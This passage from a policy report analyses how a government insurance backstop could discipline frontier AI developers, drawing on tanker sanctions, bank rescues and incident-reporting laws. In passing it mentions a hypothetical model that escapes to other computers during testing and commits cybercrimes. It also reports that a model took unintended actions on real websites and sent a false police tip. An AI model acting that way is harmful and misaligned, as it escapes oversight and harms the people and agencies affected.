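A single accident could also turn into a general failure. If one developer's model caused a disaster and nobody knew whether competing models had the same flaw, customers and insurers might abandon other developers too, as investors fled money market funds after Lehman failed. An excluded developer would have a strong incentive to claim that its rivals' models shared the flaw, since the argument for rescuing it would be stronger if they were also in danger. Officials could refuse a rescue much more easily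 if independent testers could show within days that the rivals' models were safe to switch to.

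## Whether an excluded developer would move abroad or hide its risks

A government that could manage without a developer might still hesitate to exclude it from the backstop, for fear that the company would move abroad or become more secretive. A developer could move abroad but stay open to inspection, or stay at home but tell the authorities as little as possible. Secrecy seems the more serious danger, because exclusion alone gives a developer little reason to leave.

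### What would have to move

A company can move its legal seat abroad with a shareholder vote and some paperwork, but this would do little to reduce its liability. Courts generally apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, so a developer registered in Singapore would still owe damages to an American hospital that its model had harmed. The hospital might have more trouble collecting if the developer kept its assets abroad, but a court could order the developer's American customers to pay the hospital the money they owed the developer.

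The rest of the company would be harder to move. Its engineers would have to agree to go, and competitors would hire those who refused. The developer could copy its models to another country within hours, but it would need enough chips there to run them, and it would still have to pay for the American data centres it had agreed to rent. Most of its customers would stay where they were.

The government might use export controls to stop a developer from taking its best models abroad. The Trump administration has used them to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to CSIS. No developer appears to have tried to move its best models abroad, so it is hard to say how strictly officials would enforce the controls. When the Pentagon cut Anthropic off in 2026, the company went to court and stayed in the United States.

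### What the cover is worth

Suppose a developer has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing an accident for which the backstop would pay $50 billion. On average, the cover saves it $250 million a year:

0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much in less than a day and a half. A cautious developer might value the cover at more than its average payout, because a $50 billion bill would do so much damage. But at three times the average payout, the cover would still be worth only about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. If a move abroad interrupted sales for a week, a developer of that size would lose about $1.3 billion, which is more than five years of average payouts.

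An excluded developer that moved abroad would be just as exposed there unless someone offered to insure it. Moving would not free it from the backstop's conditions, because those would have stopped applying when it lost its cover.

These figures also suggest that the threat of exclusion is weak. In the earlier two-stage example, following the rules cost a developer $2 billion a year, and no developer would spend that much to keep cover worth $250 million. The threat is stronger if accidents are likelier or larger. With a 1 percent chance each year of a $280 billion loss, the cover would pay out an average of $2.8 billion a year. Some of that would go to victims whom the developer could not have paid anyway, so its owners would not gain from it. Still, a developer would do more to avoid losing such valuable cover, and might then consider moving abroad. A government that wants a strong threat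 must therefore ensure that a developer could not avoid it by leaving.

### When leaving would pay

If developers needed cover to operate, as reactor owners do, an excluded developer would lose its whole business instead of $250 million a year.

Whether moving abroad would help an excluded developer depends on what the requirement applies to. If developers needed cover to train models in the United States, an excluded developer could train them elsewhere. But if they needed cover to sell to American customers, moving would help only a developer that was willing to give up those customers. The insurance rule at oil ports is like the requirement on sales, because it applies to tankers wherever they are registered.

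An excluded developer might also gain by leaving if another state offered it cheap cover. A rich country might consider $250 million a year a low price for attracting a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. But it would be promising up to $50 billion, much of it to people in other countries, and the developer's customers would have to believe that the country would pay. China is already planning a public reserve to back AI insurance, although American export controls would make it hard for a leading American developer to move there.

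### Iranian oil in 2012

Governments offered replacement cover when Europe cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. From July 1, 2012, the European Union banned its insurers from covering Iranian cargoes. The ban applied even to oil bound for countries outside the EU, according to *Iran Sanctions* (2012), a notice from the insurer West P&I to its members. Shipowners buy cover for spills and injuries mainly from P&I clubs like West, which are mutual insurers. The International Group, an association of these clubs, reinsured about 95 percent of the world's oil tankers at the time, according to InsureReinsure.

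Iran's oil exports to its main Asian buyers halved in July 2012, from 1.28 million barrels a day in June (Insurance Journal, 2012). Its total exports averaged about 1.5 million barrels a day in 2012, down from 2.5 million in 2011. The US Energy Information Administration's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013) calls the insurance measures "particularly effective".

The insurance ban probably caused less of the yearly fall than these figures suggest. Rhodium Group's *The Impact of Iran Sanctions Six Months In* puts Iran's crude exports at 1.6 million barrels a day in April, more than two months before the ban began. Buyers were also responding to an oil embargo and sanctions on payments, and some may have cut orders early because they knew the ban was coming. The sudden drop in July is better evidence of the effect of losing insurance.

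Iran's customers found several ways around the ban, Insurance Journal reported that August. China and South Korea asked Iran to deliver the oil in its own tankers, which made Iran responsible for insurance. Japan's government offered up to $7.6 billion of cover, close to the $10 billion usually available from European insurers. India let its state insurers provide up to $50 million, although a very large tanker would normally have $1 billion. Iran offered to provide insurance itself, but several countries doubted that it could pay claims, according to Mondaq's *EU Terminates Reinsurance for Iranian Petroleum Imports, Purchases or Transport*.

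Even Japan's generous cover did not quickly restore trade. In July its imports of Iranian oil were 52.5 percent lower than a year earlier.

Japan and India wanted the oil and did not need the shipowners to move. A country whose hospitals relied on an excluded AI developer might likewise insure the harm that the developer's models did to people there. The developer could accept without leaving the United States. It would regain some cover abroad, but American victims would be no better protected.

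### What outsiders would stop seeing

An insurer that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to find out how a client works. Trout notes that insurers can monitor clients, require certain safety practices, charge careless clients more and refuse to pay if a client has broken the policy's terms. Under a public backstop, the industry pool and the state would have similar reasons to monitor developers. Their access would depend largely on the agreement that provided the cover, so excluding a developer could leave a government knowing less about a company it had just caught breaking the rules.

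Insurers do not always make companies more open. Trout also records critics' examples of insurers that encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Exclusion would therefore remove a useful but not fully reliable source of scrutiny.

An excluded developer would have more reason to be careful, because it would pay for accidents itself. It would also have more reason to keep quiet about them, because a report on how a model went wrong could become evidence in a lawsuit that the developer would have to pay for.

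### Subsidiaries and self-owned insurers

Parent companies generally do not have to pay their subsidiaries' debts, so an excluded developer could put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. If the subsidiary had $100 million and caused $50 billion in damage, its victims would recover at most 0.2 percent of what it owed them, unless a court made the parent pay, as courts sometimes do.

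Companies in hazardous industries seem to have done something similar. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. Large damages give a company a strong incentive to avoid paying, and the long delay gives it many ways to do so. Ringleb and Wiggins expected companies to respond by handing dangerous tasks to separate small firms, and tested this with a regression analysis of small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980, while liability law was changing. They report that the legal changes were linked to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

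A related study, *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability* by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, supports this. Companies that could face claims from workers exposed to hazardous materials were more likely to leave stages of production to other firms, and small firms produced more in the industries concerned.

A rise in the number of small firms does not show who set them up or why, and Ringleb and Wiggins concluded only that such divestiture may be a significant problem. Ringleb worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent. Records of chemical spills in American states give mixed support. Where companies are liable even without fault, small firms have caused a disproportionate number of spills of some chemicals, including acids, ammonia and chlorine. For halogenated solvents, a family of industrial chemicals, the liability rule does not help explain the number of spills.

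The comparison with AI is also loose. Many AI accidents would come to light within days or months, leaving the parent less time to move its money. And a subsidiary that owned a leading model would have a valuable asset in the model itself. The tactic would work better for research that had not yet produced anything to sell. One of Trout's examples of an AI catastrophe is a model that escapes to other computers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. A thinly funded research subsidiary could cause that kind of accident before it had any customers.

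If the law required proof of cover, an excluded developer might try to insure itself through a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Captives can be a sensible way to save for routine losses, but they are a poor substitute for a public backstop. No outsider's money is at stake, so no outsider has a financial reason to inspect the developer. The captive might also run out of money in the same disaster that bankrupted its owner. Trout recommends barring pure captives in any law that requires AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance. A mutual would be safer because its members have reason to watch one another.

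Developers may partly self-insure even if they are not excluded. CSIS reports that Anthropic is considering using investors' money for future legal settlements. Investors might ask about safety, but unlike an insurer they would not price each risk.

### How tankers went into the shadows

The sanctions on Russian oil after 2022 illustrate the risk of secrecy more clearly than those on Iran. The G7 countries and their allies let their companies insure and carry Russian oil only if it sold below a set price. Russia responded by relying more on a so-called shadow fleet, mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance.

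Russia's shadow fleet had about 940 ships at the start of 2025, 45 percent more than a year earlier, according to S&P figures reported by The New York Times and cited in Ukrinform's *About 17% of world's tankers belong to Russia's shadow fleet*. In *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker*, Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues (2026) calculated that the fleet carried 70 percent of Russia's seaborne crude in May 2026. More than 90 percent of the shadow tankers carrying crude that month were over 15 years old. Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues work at the KSE Institute in Kyiv, which favours tighter sanctions.

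Hilgenstock, Kravtsev and Pavytska (2025), in *Oil Spill Insurance and the Shadow Fleet*, searched every public database of insured ships they could find, 42 in total. The table gives their results for tankers that carried oil in 2024.

| What the tanker carried | Share with International Group insurance |
|---|---|
| Only oil from outside Russia | More than 90% |
| Russian oil products | 56.2% |
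| Russian crude oil | 29.4% |

For tankers with no known links to the sanctioning countries, an insurer could be identified in only 6.3 percent of cases. Some of the other tankers probably had insurance, since one large Russian insurer does not disclose which ships it covers. But a coastal country can't tell which of these tankers could pay for a spill.

Oman faced this problem after the Caroline Bezengi, a 25-year-old tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil, ran aground there on June 30, 2026. By August the oil had reached the mainland, and the ship had no recognised Western insurer, according to MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026). FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) reports that the registered owner had already dissolved, and puts the cost of the clean-up at $200 million to $500 million.

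Poor insurance did not necessarily cause the accident, because the ship had reported trouble weeks earlier after an apparent explosion. The international fund for tanker spills refused to pay because it considered the incident an act of war, not because the ship was poorly insured. But a well-insured ship with a known owner would have given Oman someone to pursue for compensation.

Hiding has been costly for Russia too. In spring 2026 it had more crude to export than its shadow fleet could carry, so it used more Western shipping, according to a KSE note quoted in S&P Global's *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat* (2026). In July the share of its crude on tankers linked to the G7 reached its highest level in a year. Lin (2026) connects this to an earlier fall in the oil price that had briefly brought Russia's main export crude below the price caps. So some of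 the trade returned to open channels when that was legal, which is an argument for giving an excluded AI developer a way to earn its cover back.

A frontier developer could not hide its identity as a tanker can. Oil is equally useful whoever ships it, but a hospital wants to know who made the model it uses and who will fix it. The developer could still hide what happened inside the company, such as a dangerous experiment or a failed safety test. That might be harder to detect than a tanker, which satellites can track.

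The sanctions were also much harsher than exclusion from a backstop would be. They cut shipowners off from Western insurers, whereas an excluded developer could still buy whatever private insurance was available and sell its models legally. It would have less need to hide, unless the law required developers to have cover in order to operate.

### Fear of driving companies away

Governments sometimes hold back because they expect companies to go elsewhere. In April 2026 the EU postponed a full ban on maritime services for Russian oil. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports a worry that a ban would shift business to operators outside the EU without reducing Russia's exports enough to justify the cost.

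Some tankers did switch to the Russian flag for safety. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 did so, most after being sanctioned, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian* (2026). But changing a ship's flag is mostly a matter of registration, and Russia had an interest in protecting these ships because they carried its oil. An AI developer would have to find a state with as strong an interest in protecting it, and then move much more than its registration.

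Even so, a dominant developer would have an incentive to threaten to leave whether or not it intended to go. Officials could test the threat by asking which chips, staff and customers the company would take with it, and who would insure it abroad.

### Reporting accidents in 2026

AI developers already have trouble disclosing accidents promptly, even with no backstop to be excluded from. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In July, one of its models had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Part of that delay was in noticing the mistake, and the threat of punishment can't make a company report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

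The same day, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately. It said it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections, but it did not specify a penalty, as Eastland reports. The law is also unsettled on whether developers are responsible for securing their models against harmful use, so a developer might worry that reporting an incident would help a court find it responsible.

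About five weeks later, the task force changed its approach and recommended that agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. An unnamed official said the older standards might discourage companies from sharing important information (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

This is only a recommendation, and there is no evidence yet that it has produced more reports. But it shows that officials were worried enough about silence to soften a warning they had just given. A government running a backstop would face the same choice, because it would want to threaten developers with exclusion for breaking the rules but also want them to admit their breaches.

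The penalties for a violation could depend on whether the developer reported it. Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken a safety condition and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that regulators will find out on their own. It expects ten more years of cover worth $250 million a year, or $2.5 billion in total before discounting. The table compares two policies.

| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding |
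|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion for any violation | $2.5 billion | $750 million |
| One-year suspension if reported, permanent exclusion if hidden | $250 million | $750 million |

The developer hides the violation under the stricter policy but reports it under the more lenient one, where it would report whenever it thought the chance of discovery was above 10 percent. Developers might treat the one-year suspension as a minor penalty, however, so a government would probably have to reserve it for violations that a developer reported promptly and did not repeat.

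### Reporting duties without cover

Many of these problems would be smaller if the law, rather than the backstop, imposed the duty to report, because it would then bind both insured and excluded developers. Some American states have begun to impose such duties. California already requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

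These laws address much of the objection that a government would not know about an excluded developer's risks. But their fines are small. Anthropic took in more than $1 million every ten minutes in the third quarter of 2026, and such a fine would matter little to a developer facing billions of dollars in lawsuits. Audits would probably do more than reporting deadlines, because a company cannot avoid an audit by deciding that an event was not serious enough to report.

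The tanker industry has had a universal duty of this kind for decades. Under an international convention, every ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of persistent oil (crude and other heavy oils) must have a certificate confirming its insurance or other financial security. The country where the ship is registered checks the insurance and issues the certificate, but RUSI notes that weak registries have made only limited checks. Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* argues for encouraging registering countries to demand adequate insurance. The EU acted more directly in November 2026, when it imposed new sanctions on the shadow fleet's owners, managers and insurers, according to *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (Schuler 2026).

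An AI developer that stayed in the United States would find it much harder to choose a lenient inspector than a shipowner does. The government could send its own experts, and could punish false reports whether or not the developer had cover. Oversight would be even easier if the backstop agreement let inspectors keep visiting for several years after an exclusion. The developer would have to accept that term when it joined, while it still wanted the cover.

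## Ways to make refusal believable, or to do without it

In the earlier two-stage model, a refusal that does $500 billion of damage makes sense only if it produces deterrence worth at least $400 billion. With four other developers watching and a reputation that lasts eight years, it would produce only about $206 billion.

A government could close the remaining gap of $194 billion by reducing D, the damage from a refusal, or by making it costly to break its promise. Alternatively, it could leave the gap open and change what owners lose in a rescue, so that expecting one no longer makes them careless.

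### Reducing the damage from a refusal

The simplest step is to separate compensation for victims from coverage for the developer. In the $300 billion accident described earlier, at least $149 billion in claims would go unpaid. If saving the company is the only way to pay the victims, officials who refuse a rescue also leave them unpaid. A fund that pays victims regardless of the company's conduct, as California's wildfire fund does, removes this reason for a rescue. The state can then take over the victims' claims and pursue the company in bankruptcy.

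Such a fund could run out of money in one large accident. It could also give business customers less reason to ask whether a supplier was safe. The fund might therefore pay bystanders in full but cover only part of the losses of businesses that chose to use the model.

Using several suppliers across government also reduces D, as the Pentagon concluded after its dispute with Anthropic. But agencies may drift back to a single supplier, because a second one costs money every year and its value becomes clear only in an emergency. Having two suppliers also gives little protection if their systems run in the same data centres or share a flaw.

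In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had an unplanned rehearsal for losing access to its models. On June 12, the company received a government order barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that it had to disable both models abruptly for every customer to comply. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

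Customers therefore did without one of the leading models for almost three weeks. But they could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. If Anthropic had failed, they might have lost those too.

### What a handover would need

Another operator might be able to keep a failed developer's models running. It would first need the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. A developer could leave a copy with a trusted third party, which would release it if the developer failed. Each copy gives thieves another target, so the third party would need security as good as the developer's own.

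The operator would also need a legal right to use the weights. A customer that licensed a copy in advance could probably keep using it after the developer went bankrupt, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. The firm thinks American bankruptcy law protects a license to weights held as trade secrets, but may give weaker protection to a customer that only buys access to a service. Most businesses buy only access, so a government preparing for a handover should acquire licenses before it needs them.

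Other property may be harder to transfer. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that a developer's code and data may depend on licensed components and other companies' infrastructure, which makes it hard to establish what a bankrupt developer owns. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* explains that privacy law in California and the European Union also restricts the sale of personal data for purposes the company did not disclose when it collected the data. A new operator could run a finished model without its training data, but might not be able to take over customers' stored records.

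To keep engineers from leaving, developers could set aside money for retention payments that only a court-appointed administrator could spend. Export controls could also disrupt a handover. The June order applied to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, and a similar order then would remove some of the people who knew the model best.

The quickest way to secure chips would be to leave the model on the same computers and change who pays for them. Contracts could give a new operator the right to take over the developer's lease at the same price. The best operator might be a cloud company that already hosts the model, because a rival developer would be tempted to neglect the model and keep its customers. Some cloud companies also make competing models, however.

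In classified systems, the new operator's staff would need security clearances, which can take months. OpenAI and xAI already supply models for the Pentagon's classified work, so they could probably take over faster than a newcomer.

If the failed developer's model had caused the accident, the operator would need a safe earlier version, which someone would have to keep in working order.

No developer or government appears to have published a plan for another company to take over a failed developer's models. The closest American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, announced on July 23 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring ways to move operations that depend on a model to a backup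 system or an earlier version. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights.

These provisions would help with a handover, but they assume the developer still exists. The bill names nobody to run the backup if the developer has gone bankrupt.

Even an imperfect handover plan could make refusal worthwhile. If it prevented two-fifths of the $500 billion in damage, D would fall to $300 billion, and a government with an eight-year reputation would gain slightly by refusing. But officials would have to trust the plan enough to use it. The Swiss authorities had a highly rated plan for Credit Suisse and chose a merger instead. Yearly rehearsals, in which hospitals and government agencies switched to the backup, would give officials better evidence than a written plan.

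### Making the threat costly to abandon

A commitment device adds a further cost of a rescue, C, to the fiscal cost, F, and the lost deterrence, R. The government then refuses if:

D ≤ F + R + C

With the original figures, C would have to be worth $194 billion to the officials making the decision. If better preparation reduced D to $350 billion, C would need to be worth only $44 billion. Nobody can price a broken promise this precisely, but a commitment device is more likely to work when the decision is already close.

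A law could forbid public support for any developer that had lost its cover, but the legislature could repeal the law within days, and everyone who relied on the developer would be asking for repeal. A government could also get around the law without repealing it. Scherer's report for the Open Markets Institute adopts the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. If the law banned only overt bailouts, Congress could still cap the developer's liability after the accident, which would save the owners a great deal of money without paying the company anything.

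A broader law would also have to restrict government contracts, which would be difficult to enforce.

An independent board would be better at deciding on exclusion than on rescue. While a developer was still healthy, the board could determine whether it had broken a condition and withdraw its cover. But if the board controlled only the cover, it could not stop the Treasury from lending money later. If it also controlled rescues, it would face the same pressure as elected officials. The Federal Reserve was formally independent in 2008, yet Ball found that the Treasury Secretary made the decision about Lehman.

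Lawmakers could instead require a public vote before any rescue, so that those who had pledged to refuse would have to break their promise openly. But a frightened legislature can approve a rescue within days, as the House did with TARP, and the president may have other money to use, as Bush did for the carmakers. The rule would therefore have to cover existing emergency funds. Even then, Congress could suspend it in the same vote that approved the rescue.

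Governments could make exclusion easier by making it automatic. If cover expired every year unless a board certified that the developer had met the conditions, officials would have to act to keep a violator in the scheme. The pressure would then shift to the board, which might judge a dominant developer leniently to avoid a fight.

### Rescues that owners would fear

A government that cannot persuade a developer that it would refuse a rescue can make the rescue expensive for the owners. In the earlier example, spending $2 billion on compliance removed a 1 percent chance of a disaster, which cost the owners $300 billion after a refusal but only $60 billion after a rescue. Suppose they instead lose $250 billion in a rescue. If q is the chance of a rescue as they see it, they comply when:

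0.01 × (300 − 50q) ≥ 2

Even if they are certain of a rescue (q = 1), complying saves them $2.5 billion. The table shows what they gain or lose by complying, after paying the $2 billion.

| Chance of a rescue, as the owners see it | Net result if a rescue costs them $60 billion | Net result if a rescue costs them $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Gain of $1 billion | Gain of $1 billion |
| 50% | Loss of $0.2 billion | Gain of $0.75 billion |
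| 100% | Loss of $1.4 billion | Gain of $0.5 billion |

Under the harsher rescue, the owners do better by complying at all of these odds, but only slightly. If later contracts, tax relief or a generous settlement returned more than $50 billion to them, they would again do better by breaking the rules.

A government could widen the margin in favor of compliance by treating compliant developers more gently. Suppose compliance only cuts the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the cover limits a compliant developer's loss to $60 billion. A violator that is sure of a punitive rescue expects to lose 2 percent of $250 billion, or $5 billion. A compliant developer expects to lose $0.6 billion and spends $2 billion on safety, for a total of $2.6 billion, which is $2.4 billion less than the violator's expected loss.

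The best time to agree on these terms is when a developer joins the backstop. The developer could agree that the state would receive five-sixths of the company if it broke the conditions and later needed public money. Shareholders who had consented to this would have a weaker case than Starr had over AIG. The terms should also apply to any sale the state arranged, since Credit Suisse's shareholders received about 3 billion francs from such a sale.

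Developers could hold back part of their executives' pay until several years after a model's release, and cancel it if the company had broken the rules, so that executives who had already sold their shares would still have something to lose. To make lenders careful too, the agreement would have to convert some of the developer's debt into shares.

### Charging for a breach

Repayment after an accident works only if the developer still has an income and someone can establish what went wrong. Dattani and two co-authors observe that most liability cases end in settlements written by lawyers rather than in expert investigations. A fund that charged developers according to fault would therefore need its own investigators, with a right to see the developers' records.

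Larger retentions are a weaker penalty than their size suggests. Suppose a breach raised a developer's retention from $500 million to $20 billion. If the chance of a loss of $20 billion or more were 1 percent a year, the change would cost the developer an average of $195 million a year, less than a tenth of what it saved by breaking the rules. A developer that went bankrupt might pay less.

Officials could collect a surcharge without waiting for an accident, at a time when they had no emergency to fear. If a developer paid an extra $2 billion for every year in which it broke the rules, it would save nothing by breaking them, whether or not it expected a rescue. The surcharge would be about 3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so a company of its size could pay it without interrupting any service.

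The difficulty is detecting violations. If regulators caught only 30 percent of them, the surcharge would have to be about $6.7 billion to have the same effect.

AI Frontiers' proposal for catastrophe bonds would base a surcharge on an index of each developer's safety, compiled from independent audits. It assumes that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money each year and would charge 10 to 14 percent in return. If a bad audit doubled the expected loss, the same formula would give 20 to 28 percent. But each developer would pay only about $10 million a year at first, so doubling the price would add just another $10 million. A penalty large enough to change a dominant developer's behaviour would have to come from the charge for public cover. Governments have rarely set such charges well, and officials might reduce them for a company they relied on.

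### Cover that nobody can lose

If a government cannot believably threaten to exclude a dominant developer, it could instead require every frontier developer to buy cover that cannot be withdrawn. It would then discipline developers through licensing, the price of the cover and repayment after an accident.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which the government promises to cover developers and charges each one a fee based on its risk. Because there is little accident data, the fees would be based on surveys of experts, including the developers' own. The surveys would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method designed to reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. The fees would help fund safety research, with public money added to what developers chose to contribute to each project.

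In another 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout gives reasons for making insurance compulsory. One is that developers are partly judgment-proof. Another is that the developers that most underestimate the danger may be the most successful, since they would move fastest, and they would be the least likely to buy cover voluntarily. A mandate also brings in safer companies, which spreads the risk and keeps premiums down.

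By 2025 Trout favoured a mandate that would encourage developers to form a specialised mutual insurer for catastrophic risks. The experience of American reactor owners suggests that such a mutual should collect money from the start. From 1975 the owners had to share one another's losses, but they owed money only after an accident. Trout notes that they formed an effective body to regulate themselves only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance.

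*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposed funds for AI victims that would rely on private contributions from the industry rather than state backing, with riskier companies paying more. It considered a crisis large enough to exhaust such a fund a highly remote possibility. That judgement looks dated now that a leading developer warns investors of catastrophic losses beyond what insurers can cover. If such a fund ran out, people would still expect the state to help, even though the state had charged nothing for that protection.

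Compulsory cover at least makes developers pay for protection they might otherwise get free. Trout and colleagues report that the American nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net profit. But no accident has reached the public layer, so the profit doesn't show that the price was right.

The main objection is that permanent cover would guarantee a dominant developer's survival. Investors would know that no liability claim could destroy the company, so they would lend to it at lower rates, much as they did to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If smaller rivals gained less from the guarantee, the dominant developer would become even harder to replace.

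The guarantee would be narrower than this suggests. Liability cover pays victims but not the developer's operating costs, and it does not stop customers from leaving, so a company whose model had caused a disaster could go bankrupt even with every claim against it settled. The objection is more convincing for an accident like the $300 billion one, where the damages alone would probably have bankrupted the developer. In that case, permanent cover would protect the owners unless the state also took their shares or made the company repay. If the state waited until after the accident to decide whether to do either, it would again be tempted to be lenient with a company it needed.

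Licensing has a similar weakness if the only penalty is closing the company. But a regulator could stop a developer from releasing its next model and leave the current one in service. Customers would lose nothing they already had, while the developer would fall behind its rivals. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further by taking existing models away. It was based on national security, and the government lifted it within three weeks, but it shows that officials will restrict a leading developer's best products when customers can keep using others.

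### Government shareholdings

In 2026, politicians and AI companies discussed giving the public shares in leading developers. None of the proposals was mainly about insurance, but they would change what it costs the state to exclude a developer from a backstop.

President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). One idea was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, but Anthropic was not taking part. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but the AI plan had no legal mechanism (Stan, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026).

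Sam Altman then suggested that all the leading AI companies give the US government 5 percent of their shares, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). In October Trump was still undecided about taking a stake. He told TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). As of early December, the government does not appear to hold such a stake in any frontier developer.

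A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further by imposing a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The public would own half of each company, and an independent commission would use the public's votes to block harmful decisions.

A commission with half the votes could make exclusion less necessary, because it could demand safety tests, see internal reports and help replace managers before an accident. A 5 percent stake would bring much less influence.

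With either stake, the state would also lose money by refusing a rescue. In the earlier example, an ordinary rescue preserves $240 billion of the owners' wealth. If the state owned half the company, $120 billion of that would be public money, and the deterrence needed to justify a refusal would rise from $400 billion to $520 billion. With a 5 percent stake, it would rise only to $412 billion.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, argues that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But the fund would still shrink, and the plan is to pay every American more than $1,000 a year from it. If a developer that made up a tenth of the fund collapsed, each person's payment would fall by about $100,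 giving voters who might otherwise oppose a bailout a personal reason to want one.

A shareholding could also distort decisions well before a collapse. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict of interest for a government that regulates a company it partly owns. The same conflict gave the American and Japanese governments reasons to treat AIG and TEPCO leniently. If the state owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, it would lose more by excluding OpenAI than by excluding Anthropic, and Anthropic could cite this unequal interest in court if it lost its own backstop.

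Equal stakes in every leading developer, as Altman suggested, would reduce that problem. If one developer failed and its customers moved to the others, the state would gain on some shares what it lost on the rest. This would not help if several developers failed together.

A government could avoid most of the conflict by holding a right to receive shares only if a developer broke the backstop's conditions. Before a breach, it would own no shares whose value exclusion could destroy. But it would also have no votes to prevent the breach, so it would still need inspectors inside the company.
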